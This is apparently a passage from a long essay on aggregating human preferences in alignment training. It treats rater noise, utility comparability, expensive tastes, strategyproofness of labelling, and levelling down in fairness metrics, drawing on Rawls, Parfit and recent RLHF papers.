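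Showing users the same pair of answers repeatedly can't separate the size of their stake from the noise in their choices. A 73 percent chance of choosing the preferred answer fits a small stake with little noise as well as a large stake with a lot of noise. *The Sign Estimator* resolves this by assuming that noise is equal for every user. It also assumes an outside option worth 0 to everyone, which fixes the constant in each user's utility, though the paper's goal of maximising average utility doesn't depend on those constants.

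The result for the hundred users could change if some users choose less consistently than others. Suppose users in C choose Q over P 88 percent of the time, as the table's gap of 2 implies. If users in A chose P over Q less than about 57 percent of the time, the sum of fitted rewards would be higher for Q. The data wouldn't show whether users in A cared very little about the difference between P and Q or cared a lot and chose carelessly.

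Pooled training gives less weight to users as they become more decided, so their influence levels off, but with a separate reward model for each user, the influence of someone who never wavers grows without limit unless the developer caps the scores. A developer trying to maximise the same sum can therefore give the same user too little or too much influence, depending on the method.

A fitted reward resembles an older unit of welfare, the smallest difference a person can notice. d'Aspremont repeats an objection to that unit by the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Two voters disagree about two candidates, and each also judges 98 people who aren't standing. One voter ranks the 98 one by one between the two candidates, and so distinguishes 99 steps from best to worst. The other cares about a single issue, sorts everyone into "for" and "against", and so distinguishes only one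 step. Counting steps gives the first voter the decision, but that voter may not feel more strongly. Similarly, a professional editor may reliably notice differences between drafts that matter little to her, while an anxious patient may waver between two explanations of a diagnosis even though they matter a great deal to him.

People seem to differ widely in how consistently they rate things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. When the same person rated nearly identical material more than once, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems harm ratings of 100 and 0,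 apparently because they were worded differently. Someone who rates this erratically probably also chooses erratically between answers, although these figures cover only ratings.

PluriHarms also suggests that weighting people by consistency isn't neutral. Annotators who contradicted themselves less than the median rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. If choices between answers follow the same pattern, summing fitted rewards would make an assistant stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. The way the study measured consistency may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. The annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences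 in consistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to correct for the differences.

### Possible repairs

Developers can make up for the missing comparisons in several ways, but each adds a moral assumption. The table applies some of these methods to P and Q, using the original utilities. A lower regret score is better.

| Measure | Worst group's score under P | Worst group's score under Q | Maximin picks | Sum over users picks |
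|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utility | 2 | 4 | Q | P |
| Gain over S | −1 | 1 | Q | P |
| Gain over P | 0 | −3 | P | P |
| Win rate against S | 27% | 73% | Q | Q |
| Regret | 2 | 3 | P | P |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.57 | Q | P |
| Rescaled, with one very bad policy added | 0.90 | 0.57 | P | P |

Measuring each group's gain over a reference policy cancels the constants, but it also treats that policy as a fair starting point. If the reference is S, which serves everyone equally, maximin picks Q. If the reference is P, maximin keeps P, because moving to Q counts as a loss of 3 for A. Whenever the reference is one of the available policies, maximin over gains never leaves any group worse off than under the reference. This protects groups that are already well off as much as vulnerable ones, and a group that the reference serves badly gets no extra priority.

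A common zero also doesn't give the groups a common unit. d'Aspremont shows that comparing people's zero points without comparing their units isn't enough to avoid the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem. The Nash product doesn't need common units only because it gives the zero a special role and is applied only to options that leave everyone above zero.

A group's win rate, which looks like a more neutral measure, is the share of comparisons in which its members prefer the trained policy's answer to another policy's. Chakraborty and colleagues measure it against the original model, and Mukherjee and colleagues against a maximin policy trained on the true rewards. The usual justification for it would be that every comparison should count as one vote, whether the difference is trivial or serious. If the trained policy wins 60 percent of a group's comparisons through slightly better wording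 and loses the other 40 percent by giving dangerous advice, the group's win rate is still 60 percent.

Win rates cannot exceed 100 percent, so very large gains raise them little more than moderate ones do. In the example, users in A prefer Q to S in 98 percent of comparisons, and P raises this only to 99.9 percent. Users in C prefer Q to S in 73 percent of comparisons but P to S in only 27 percent. The average win rate over all hundred users is therefore 95 percent for Q and 92 percent for P, even though P has the greater total utility. A developer who evaluates policies by average win rate is already partly favouring the worse-off, perhaps without realising it. If a group's choices are erratic, its win rate stays close to 50 percent whatever the policy does, and a worst-group rule may wrongly classify the group as poorly served.

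Regret is the difference between two of the same group's scores, so the constants cancel again. Minimising the largest regret favours P, as Savage's rule did earlier. If the developer can mix P and Q, the best mixture uses Q 40 percent of the time and leaves groups A and C each 1.2 points short of their best scores. This rule makes the moral assumption that people's claims depend on how much better they could have done, rather than on how well off they are. A group that does badly under every policy has little regret, so it has a much weaker claim than a group that could do extremely well.

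Rescaling sets each group's worst available policy to 0 and its best to 1. It is the only one of these repairs that removes differences in units as well as constants. But it treats every group as having the same amount at stake, so a choice between two fonts counts as much as a choice between safe and unsafe medical advice. The result also depends on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose the developer adds a policy that gives A and B a utility of 3 each but insults the users in C, who get −16. On C's new scale, P rises from 0 to 0.9, and maximin selects P instead of Q. This violates the independence condition that d'Aspremont and Gevers used for leximin, under which the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities under those two.

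The remaining repair is to ask people directly how well the assistant serves them. This is the only one that tries to measure levels, and it assumes that people are the best judges of how well off they are. Users who have learned to expect little from software may report that they are satisfied with poor answers. A direct comparison also requires that the same number mean the same thing to different people, and the evidence on rating scales is discouraging. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied the scores that 1,394 people in PRISM gave to answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and fitted each person's scores as

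$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j$$

where $r_i$ is a shared reward model's score for answer $i$. The slope $\alpha_j$ shows how strongly person $j$'s ratings respond to that score, and the offset $\beta_j$ shows how high they tend to rate in general. Allowing for individual slopes and offsets reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6 percent, compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Offsets alone accounted for most of this, with a reduction of 7.5 percent. The adjustment had no effect on how often the model predicted which of two answers a person preferred, because an offset and a positive slope can't change the order of that person's scores.

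The offsets are hard to interpret because someone who gives an average of 40 where others give 70 may be a harsh marker or may be badly served by the assistant. Subtracting the offset assumes harsh marking and erases the difference in levels that a worst-group objective needs. Leaving it in assumes that the whole difference is dissatisfaction. Averages over large groups may be more reliable, since Raj found that age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained very little of the variation in slopes and offsets. The only clear link, between gender and the offset, explained less than 2 percent of the variation. Individual marking habits may therefore largely cancel out within a demographic group, but the finding doesn't show whether they would also do so within a group that a developer formed from people with similar tastes.

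If a developer can establish that the same rating means the same level of satisfaction for everyone, leximin can be applied using only the order of the ratings. A sum of the ratings would still be unreliable, because a rise from 40 to 50 may be a larger improvement than a rise from 80 to 90. A developer who wants to put the worst-off first therefore has a good reason to collect ratings as well as comparisons, and to check what users mean by their ratings.

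## Users who are hard to satisfy

Even if a low rating meant the same level of satisfaction for everyone, it wouldn't show why a user was dissatisfied. One user may not understand the answers, while another understands them but is never pleased. Maximin treats the two alike. Arrow pointed out that someone who can't get much pleasure from anything may well be the worst-off person in a society. A society that follows maximin would then set its policy for that person's benefit, even though extra income hardly helps them. The utilitarian rule has the opposite bias, because it moves wealth towards the people who enjoy it most.

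An *expensive taste* is a preference that takes unusually many resources to satisfy as fully as other people's. If the worst-off are the people whose preferences are least satisfied, anyone with expensive enough tastes can direct how everyone else's resources are used. Rawls avoids this by comparing people's *primary goods* instead of their satisfaction. These goods are useful for almost any plan of life: basic liberties, free choice of occupation, positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. The philosopher Richard Arneson notes in *Rawls Responsibility and Distributive Justice* that Rawls uses income and wealth as a rough proxy when identifying the worst-off.

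Arrow tested Rawls's measure of how well off people are with two cases. In the first, one person is satisfied with water and soy flour, and another is desperate without old claret and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, they are equally well off by this measure, and few people would want to give the claret drinker more. The second case is a haemophiliac, who in 1973 needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. By the same measure, the haemophiliac is as well off as a healthy person with the same income, which is much harder to accept.

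### Taste, need and responsibility

Rawls replied that people have some part in forming their own preferences. Those with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to the income they could expect, and it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of a lack of foresight or self-discipline. Society is responsible for providing fair shares of primary goods, and individuals for fitting their aims to those shares. A strong desire for something doesn't by itself create a claim to it. Rawls had no comparable reply about the haemophiliac. He again set special medical needs aside, and conceded that if his approach couldn't deal even with ordinary medical needs, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned.

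Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975) separates the urgency of a claim from the strength of the preference behind it. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than the food, but his claim on others for help building it is weaker than a claim for help getting enough to eat. We seem to judge urgency by an objective standard, one that doesn't rest solely on the preferences of the people affected. Scanlon admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

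Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, proposed equality of resources. He imagined shipwrecked people who bid for everything on their island, each with the same number of clamshells. Someone who loves a rare food can buy it but then has less of other things, so people with expensive tastes bear the cost themselves. For disabilities, Dworkin added an imaginary insurance market. People know how common a disability is but not whether they have it, and the cover they would typically buy determines how much help disabled people should get. The haemophiliac therefore has a substantial but limited claim, whereas maximin over satisfaction sets no limit as long as the person remains worst off.

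G. A. Cohen and Arneson thought Dworkin should have asked whether people chose a disadvantage, or could have avoided it, rather than whether it came from their tastes or their resources. On their view, someone who deliberately cultivates a love of claret has no complaint, but someone whose upbringing left them with an expensive taste they can't change has had bad luck, much like a person born with an illness.

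Sen objected to Rawls's measure for a different reason. Equal goods don't give people equal *capability*, which is what they are able to do or be. A wheelchair user may need a larger income just to get around town. Unlike measuring satisfaction, measuring capability also protects disabled people who are cheerful, since a wheelchair user's good mood doesn't help them climb the stairs. Rawls later acknowledged that a measure like Sen's might be an essential complement to primary goods.

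### Low scores as a training target

The same problem arises when a developer trains an assistant on a worst-group objective. Suppose five small groups have low utilities under the current policy. The table shows each group's current utility, the highest utility it could get from any policy the developer could now train, and the difference between the two, which is the group's regret.

| Group | Utility now | Highest possible | Regret |
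|---|---|---|---|
| Needs plain language | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Uses a language the model handles badly | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Finds fault with every answer | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Wants flattery | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Wants other people to be refused answers | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The fault-finders' utility never exceeds 2.5, so no policy can raise the lowest utility above that. Once the other groups are above the fault-finders, a worst-group objective keeps adjusting the policy to suit the fault-finders, even though they would benefit least from a better assistant. It does this however much the other groups lose, until one of them falls to the fault-finders' level.

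Minimising the largest regret removes this problem, since the fault-finders have almost nothing to gain. But it treats the wish for flattery as seriously as the need for plain language, and it gives most weight to people who want the assistant to refuse other users' requests. It also gives little weight to speakers of the badly handled language. Their highest possible utility is only 4 because the developer has too little text in that language. The developer could collect more, but regret is measured against the policies available today, so past neglect of these users makes their regret smaller and gives the developer less reason to help them now.

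Cohen and Arneson's test separates some of these groups. People don't choose their first language, and few choose to have difficulty reading. But a taste for flattery may also be unchosen, and an assistant that flatters its users may have helped to create it. In that case the developer shares responsibility for the taste, which weakens Rawls's reply that people should adjust their own preferences. Even if the taste is bad luck, helping users lose it may be a better remedy than supplying more flattery, especially when they rely on the assistant's honesty about their work or health.

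A further question is whether the preference that others be refused answers should count at all. Rawls held that principles of justice limit which satisfactions have value, so a wish to oppress other people has no weight. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, though he usually took people's preferences as they are. Dworkin objected more broadly to counting *external preferences*, which concern what other people get. If ten users want information about contraception withheld from everyone else, counting their wish gives them a say in other people's answers as well as their own.

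Some preferences about the answers other people receive have a better basis. Someone who wants an assistant to refuse to explain how to make a bomb may be afraid of being a victim of it. The developer can account for this fear by counting the danger itself, which exists whether or not the possible victims have an opinion about refusals. That approach gives no weight to a wish to keep others ignorant when their knowledge threatens nobody.

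### Accuracy, intelligibility and respect

A developer could follow Rawls and Scanlon by replacing satisfaction with a short list of basic goods: accurate answers, answers the user can understand, and respectful treatment. The developer would then give priority to the group that gets least of these goods. This measure separates the five groups better than regret does. People who need plain language lack answers they can understand, and speakers of a language the assistant handles badly often lack accurate answers as well. Fault-finders and people who want flattery may lack neither. Satisfying users who want the assistant to refuse other people would take basic goods away from those people.

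Developers can also check much of this list without asking users how satisfied they are. Nguyen and colleagues similarly measured how accurately a model answered factual questions for different simulated groups.

Sen's objection to Rawls's list also applies to this one. Suppose an assistant gives everyone the same correct, 300-word explanation of how to appeal a benefits decision. A fluent reader can write the appeal, but someone who reads slowly may give up halfway. So the developer should test what people in each group can do after reading an answer, such as whether they can complete the appeal form correctly.

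Respect is the hardest item to define. A user who wants flattery may feel insulted by an honest correction, and a religious user may think a neutral account of their faith belittles it. If respect means whatever makes the user feel respected, the developer is measuring satisfaction again. Any other definition requires somebody to set a standard and defend it to the people who disagree.

A list of several goods also needs weights. A plainer answer about medication may be easier to understand but leave out a rare but important exception, so the developer must decide how much accuracy to give up for clarity. Arrow thought that combining different primary goods into one index was, in principle, as difficult as comparing people's satisfaction. He added that if everything could be reduced to a single primary good, utilitarians could add up people's amounts of it. A list of basic goods can therefore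 answer the objection about expensive tastes without giving a reason to prefer the minimum to the total.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop using preferences as the target of training. They should instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper also criticises current methods for confusing judgements about whether an answer meets a particular standard with judgements about which answer someone prefers overall. Under this approach, a developer might ask annotators whether an answer is honest or clear, even if the annotators would have preferred a different one. A user's demand for flattery would count only if the agreed standards called for it.

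This proposal deals well with preferences that most people would reject on reflection. It is less clear what happens when people can't agree on a standard. If agreement must be unanimous, anyone can veto a standard, so the people hardest to satisfy regain the power they had under maximin. If a majority is enough, a small language group may not get a standard that protects it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different systems to follow different standards, which would reduce disputes, but an assistant for the general public would still face many.

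### Overstated dissatisfaction

If a developer gives priority to dissatisfied people, others have a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. In the example of the hundred users, maximin picks policy Q, which gives group A a utility of 7, over policy P, which would give it 10. Suppose everyone in A claims that Q would give them only 1. The lowest reported utility is then 1 under Q and 2 under P, so maximin picks P, and the best-off group gets the policy it prefers by pretending to be the worst-off.

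Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the same thing can happen in MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues. A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In their example, two labellers judge two answers on two features, which could be detail and friendliness. One answer scores ½ on both features. The other scores ¾ on detail and 0 on friendliness. The first labeller cares only about detail, and the second cares equally about both, which gives these utilities:

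| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First labeller, pretending to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both labellers are honest, maximin picks the balanced answer. If the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, the balanced answer appears worthless to her, and maximin picks the detailed one. Her real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second labeller's falls to 0.375. If the policy can choose randomly between the two answers, it gives the detailed one about 57 percent of the time, and the lie still raises her expected utility to 0.64.

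Other objectives are open to manipulation too. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when a developer maximises the sum, a single labeller can destroy almost all the benefit to everyone else by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators can also gain by misreporting under pooled training, because pooled training resembles the Borda count. In the earlier Borda example, 55 labellers ranked the answers X, Y, Z, 45 ranked them Y, Z, X, and Y won. If the 55 pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y falls from 145 points to 90, Z gets 100, and X wins with 110.

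*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists minimax regret among the rules that are harder to manipulate, but users can still manipulate it. In the example of the hundred users, minimising the largest regret picks P, whose largest regret is 2 points, compared with 3 for Q. If C claimed that Q was worth 8 to it instead of 4, its regret under P would appear to be 6, and the rule would pick Q.

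One way to discourage such claims is to charge for them. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a model. The developer maximises the sum of their rewards, with a penalty for drift. A group that sees some value in every answer but isn't indifferent between them can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. Sun and colleagues remove this incentive with payments based on a standard auction design, in which each group pays for the loss that its preferences cause the others. As in Dworkin's auction, people pay for their own tastes. But they also pay for their needs, so a group that needed plain language would have to pay for the loss to every group that preferred something more sophisticated.

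Without payments, removing labellers' incentive to lie can greatly reduce average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case, or 1 percent for a hundred labellers. The proof relies on a voting theorem: with at least three possible winners, the only rule nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same voter. Because the worst case is artificial, they look for a method that does better under extra assumptions. They estimate how much weight each labeller gives to each feature and train the policy on the median weight. An extreme claim then has no more effect than a moderate one on the same side of the median. If the developer can adjust every feature independently, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons.

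The median protects the majority from exaggeration but also ignores strong needs that are real. Suppose ninety labellers find plain wording slightly tiresome and give it a weight of −0.1, while ten depend on it and give it 5. The average weight is 0.41, so even the utilitarian rule would favour plain wording. The median is −0.1, so the policy avoids plain wording. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the greatest average utility as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that the median approaches the average, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not in a case like this one, however many labellers take part.

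Following a randomly chosen person's wishes on each prompt is also strategyproof, as Wojtowicz and colleagues show in comparing this rule with standard RLHF. Lying can only get that person a worse answer, and exaggerating achieves nothing because the rule ignores how strong a preference is. Everyone has an equal share of influence, which is close in spirit to Dworkin's equal clamshells. But the ten people who depend on plain wording would get it only about one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total utility has no limit when a few people care intensely and most people weakly disagree with them. The loss was moderate in the four sets of real choices they examined, which included choices between language-model answers.

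These results show what people could gain by lying but don't measure how often they lie. An annotator paid by the hour may not care how the finished assistant behaves, whereas an organised political campaign might care a great deal. Objective tests of accuracy and comprehension make false complaints harder, since someone who says an answer is unintelligible would also have to convincingly fail a comprehension test on it.

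Wojtowicz and colleagues also provide some evidence of how much other users lose when an assistant accommodates hard-to-satisfy users. Using the choices of 2,387 people between language-model answers, they maximised total utility while guaranteeing each person a minimum. The strictest guarantee they describe for these data left nobody worse off than if the assistant had picked between two answers at random. Average utility fell as the guarantee became stricter, and a small number of people accounted for the decline. The data don't show whether those people had unusual needs, expensive tastes or hostile preferences, or had answered carelessly. A developer would need to find out, for instance by interviewing them and testing whether they understood the answers, before deciding how much the other users should give up for them.

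## Whether worst-off rules make some worse off and no one better off

Guaranteeing a minimum makes other users worse off but benefits the people it protects. Critics of equality object more seriously to *levelling down*, which makes some people worse off and no one better off. In the example of the hundred users, policy Q gives groups A, B and C utilities of 7, 6 and 4, while policy S gives everyone 3. Moving from Q to S removes all inequality but makes all hundred users worse off.

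People sometimes raise this complaint against maximin and leximin too. It is a weak objection to both rules but a strong one to several fairness measures that machine-learning researchers use.

### The objection and Temkin's reply

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality must be good in one way, however it happens. Suppose half of a population is blind, and someone blinds the rest without helping anyone. People who hold this view have to say that the result is better in one respect, which Parfit thinks we may find impossible to believe.

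Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so they would call the blinding much worse overall. But Parfit argues that nothing about it is good. Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are plausible.

Egalitarians can avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust when somebody produces or maintains it, but not bad in itself. On this view, the worse-off have a claim to be raised up, but no claim that others be brought down. But these egalitarians can't object to inequality that nobody caused. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, with people at 100 in one and 200 in the other. Egalitarians of this kind can't call that world worse than one with everyone at 140. A developer can easily accept this limitation, since its own training choices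 produce much of the inequality between its users.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion that Parfit finds incredible. He thinks it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see, and that this unfairness is bad even if removing it would help nobody. He wouldn't blind anyone, because equality is only one of the things he values. In his view, the levelling down objection gets most of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone.

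Temkin's main counterexample to the Slogan compares two outcomes. Saints fare equally well in both, but sinners fare badly in the first and better than the saints in the second. The second is worse for nobody, but many people would see some injustice in it. If they are right, then contrary to the Slogan, an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan by arguing that values such as freedom and rights concern what is good or bad for people, whereas equality of outcome doesn't.

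Temkin's example shows at most that the Slogan has exceptions. It depends on what people deserve, and someone could accept it and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. But the disagreement hardly affects the choice between Q and S, because Temkin would choose Q too. It matters more when a developer adds an inequality penalty to the objective. Suppose the developer maximises average utility minus $\lambda$ times the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups. This objective selects P if $\lambda$ is below 0.38, Q between 0.38 and 0.8, R between 0.8 and 1.9, and S above 1.9. R gives the groups 5, 5 and 4. Compared with Q, it takes two points from each user in A and one from each user in B, without making C any better off.

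### Which rules can require it

Policy $\pi'$ levels down $\pi$ if $u_i(\pi') \le u_i(\pi)$ for every user and $u_i(\pi') < u_i(\pi)$ for at least one. A rule that only minimises the gap can require levelling down, as the choice of S over Q shows.

Maximin never does. Let user $k$ be the worst off under $\pi$. Then

$$\min_i u_i(\pi') \;\le\; u_k(\pi') \;\le\; u_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_i u_i(\pi)$$

so the levelled-down policy can't have the higher minimum. The two minimums can be equal, though, as they are for Q and R, and maximin is then indifferent to the losses of the ninety users in A and B. Maximin does choose S over P if those are the only options, but that isn't levelling down, because C rises from 2 to 3.

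Leximin always ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$. Take the $k$ users with the lowest utilities under $\pi$. None of them has more than $u_{(k)}(\pi)$ under $\pi$, so none has more than that under $\pi'$ either. At least $k$ users are therefore at or below that level under $\pi'$, which means that

$$u_{(k)}(\pi') \le u_{(k)}(\pi) \quad \text{for every } k$$

The total is lower under $\pi'$, so the two ordered lists differ. At the first position where they differ, $\pi'$ has the lower number, so leximin ranks it lower.

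Whether the difference principle can require levelling down depends on how we read Rawls. Temkin notes that Rawls's leximin version permits gains to the better-off that do nothing for the worst-off, while other passages in Rawls seem to allow only inequalities that contribute to the prospects of the least fortunate. Under that stricter reading, the developer would have to choose R, because C gets 4 under both Q and R, so the extra inequality in Q is unjustified. Anyone who wants to apply Rawls's principle to training should therefore specify that they mean leximin.

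Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worse-off, think they escape the objection completely, because a loss that benefits nobody always lowers their weighted sum. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, contrasts egalitarians, who have to find some value in levelling down even if they think it worse overall, with prioritarians, who find none. Leximin has no separate term for equality either. But someone might support leximin because they value equality in itself and use the Pareto principle only as a limit. That person would never choose S over Q but would still think S better in one respect, and Parfit's objection applies to that belief.

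Temkin reports an argument by the philosopher Ingmar Persson that prioritarians' position is less secure than they think. Because they count the same gain for more when it goes to someone worse off, they deny that the value of a change depends only on how much people benefit. Temkin concludes that they shouldn't reject equality for failing a similar test. This argument against them is weak, because they can weight people's gains differently and still accept the Slogan, which says that nothing improves unless someone gains. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* also treats the Slogan as compatible with different ways of weighting gains and losses.

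### Fairness methods that lowered performance

Levelling down also happens in practice. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) examines methods that make a system's performance more equal between groups. It describes a hypothetical program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and has lower *recall* for Black patients, meaning it identifies a smaller share of those who will become ill. Suppose recall is 80 percent for white patients and 60 percent for Black patients, and the developer can raise recall for Black patients to 70 percent before false alarms become too common. The developer could close the remaining gap by lowering recall for white patients to 70 percent. The program would then miss ten more of every hundred white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

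Developers can lower one group's recall without intending to. Standard methods look for the most accurate system that satisfies the fairness condition. Changing the least certain predictions adjusts a group's recall with the least loss of accuracy, since many of those predictions are wrong anyway. Both groups have such predictions, so raising the lower recall a little and lowering the higher one a little usually loses less accuracy than closing the whole gap by raising the lower one.

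Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both reached parity partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the other. This alone isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense, because one group gained and the other's loss might have been necessary for that gain. The researchers tested whether it was necessary on a standard dataset for predicting high income, where an ordinary classifier gave women favourable decisions much less often than men. They raised the women's rate to the same level as the parity method did, but without lowering the men's rate or accuracy. Compared with this alternative, the parity method left men worse off and the women's rate no higher.

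They also report a more extreme result from Zietlow and colleagues, who studied fairness methods for computer vision. Most of these methods narrowed the gap in recall between groups by lowering every group's average recall, so someone looking only at the gap would have seen an improvement. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the models had probably just deteriorated overall, since the methods didn't use separate data to check error rates.

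Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Nobody can meet a minimum by making a better-served group worse off. When they raised the minimum step by step on the income data, the women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. Raising the minimum as far as possible would apply maximin to the chosen rate. Reaching a given degree of equality this way typically lowers accuracy more than the standard methods do. The rate must also measure something people want. A classifier that gives everyone a favourable decision meets any minimum rate for such decisions, but it is useless for deciding who needs a cancer scan.

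### Fairness scores in alignment research

Researchers who train models on people's preferences have since adopted similar measures of equality. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, borrow several from economics to measure how unevenly a preference model serves its users. The Gini coefficient compares the average difference between two people with the overall average $\bar u$:

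$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j}|u_i-u_j|}{2n^2\bar u}$$

The Atkinson index has a parameter $\epsilon$ for aversion to inequality. At $\epsilon = 1$ it is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. Srewa and colleagues use a fairness index of $1/(1+\mathrm{CoV}^2)$, where CoV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. This index equals 1 whenever all groups get the same reward, however low.

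The table shows these measures for the four policies. The Gini and Atkinson rows give every user equal weight, and the fairness index gives every group equal weight. For the first three measures a lower number means more equality, and for the fairness index a higher one does.

| Measure | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best-off and worst-off | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.143 | 0.060 | 0.018 | 0 |
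| Atkinson index ($\epsilon=1$) | 0.085 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Fairness index | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | 7.20 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 3.00 |
| Average × (1 − Atkinson) | 7.69 | 6.42 | 4.89 | 3.00 |

All four equality measures rank S first and R second, although everyone is worse off under S than under R, and nobody is better off under R than under Q. The last two rows suggest a simple fix, which is to multiply the average by one minus the Gini coefficient or the Atkinson index. The resulting score falls whenever anyone loses and no one gains, and S then comes last. With the Atkinson index, this gives the family of rules that Arrow derived, with $a = \epsilon - 1$. These indices are therefore safe for adjusting an average, but not as goals on their own.

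Gowaikar and colleagues do report average performance alongside their equality measures, and one experiment shows why that is necessary. They predicted how 1,000 people had rated 100 jokes, after rescaling each person's ratings in one of three ways. With ordinary normalisation, the average squared error was 0.27 and the Gini coefficient was 0.14. With the more elaborate Mehestan scaling, the Gini coefficient improved to 0.10, but the average error rose to 0.89. The gap between the best-served and worst-served users also grew, from 0.76 to 2.19, so the worst-served user's error was at most 1.03 with ordinary normalisation and at least 2.19 with Mehestan scaling. The researchers suggest that methods like Mehestan scaling may contribute to fairness. The two methods may have put the ratings on different scales, in which case the raw errors can't be compared. But if the scales are comparable,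 Mehestan scaling served the worst-off user much worse despite its better Gini coefficient.

The Gini coefficient, when applied to errors, can also improve when the model gets worse for everyone. Suppose two users have errors of 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a coefficient of 0.167. If both errors rise by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.125 and the model looks fairer. The Atkinson index has a similar fault at its most extreme setting, where it compares the lowest value with the average. The lowest error, unlike the lowest income, belongs to the best-served user, so a developer could improve the index by serving that user worse.

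Parity constraints limit the gap directly. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (FARO), train a reward model to predict people's choices while keeping the differences between demographic groups small. The simplest version of FARO limits how far groups may differ in the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy this limit perfectly, with an average of 0.5 for every group. The ordinary training loss discourages this, since such a model predicts nobody's choices.

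The loss can't always prevent a milder kind of levelling down. Suppose the best reward model averages 0.80 for one group and 0.65 for another whose choices are harder to predict, and no model can exceed 0.65 for the second group. If the developer allows a gap of at most 0.05, the first group's average has to fall to 0.70 and the second group gains nothing. Requiring an average of at least 0.65 for each group would protect the second group without harming the first.

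FARO's published results don't suggest a general decline. On a dataset about employment, the version with the simplest constraint reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, while overall accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7 to 88.9 percent. With the language model Gemma-2-2B, it more than halved a measure of stereotyping on ambiguous questions, and accuracy on those questions fell by less than a point. But the main results give the gaps between groups, not how well each group did, so one group may have done worse while the average held steady. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticised the same omission in earlier research.

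### How levelling down can return in training

A developer who avoids all these measures and trains on the minimum can still level down, because the proofs above compare true utilities and assume that training finds the best policy.

Ties are the most direct way for a worst-off rule to make some users worse off and no one better off. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one with the utilities of Q and the other with those of R, and the reference model gives the R answer 90 percent of the time. C gets 4 from both, so under a worst-off rule only the penalty for drift matters, and the trained policy also gives the R answer 90 percent of the time. If the developer maximised the average instead, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy would almost always give the Q answer. Mixing the two objectives helps only if the average has enough weight. The policy gives the Q answer about 12 percent of the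 time with 1 percent of the weight on the average, and 99.7 percent of the time with half the weight on it.

Leximin would break the tie correctly if the developer knew C's true utilities. With separate noisy estimates for Q and R, R will rank higher about half the time, so the developer again needs a small tolerance.

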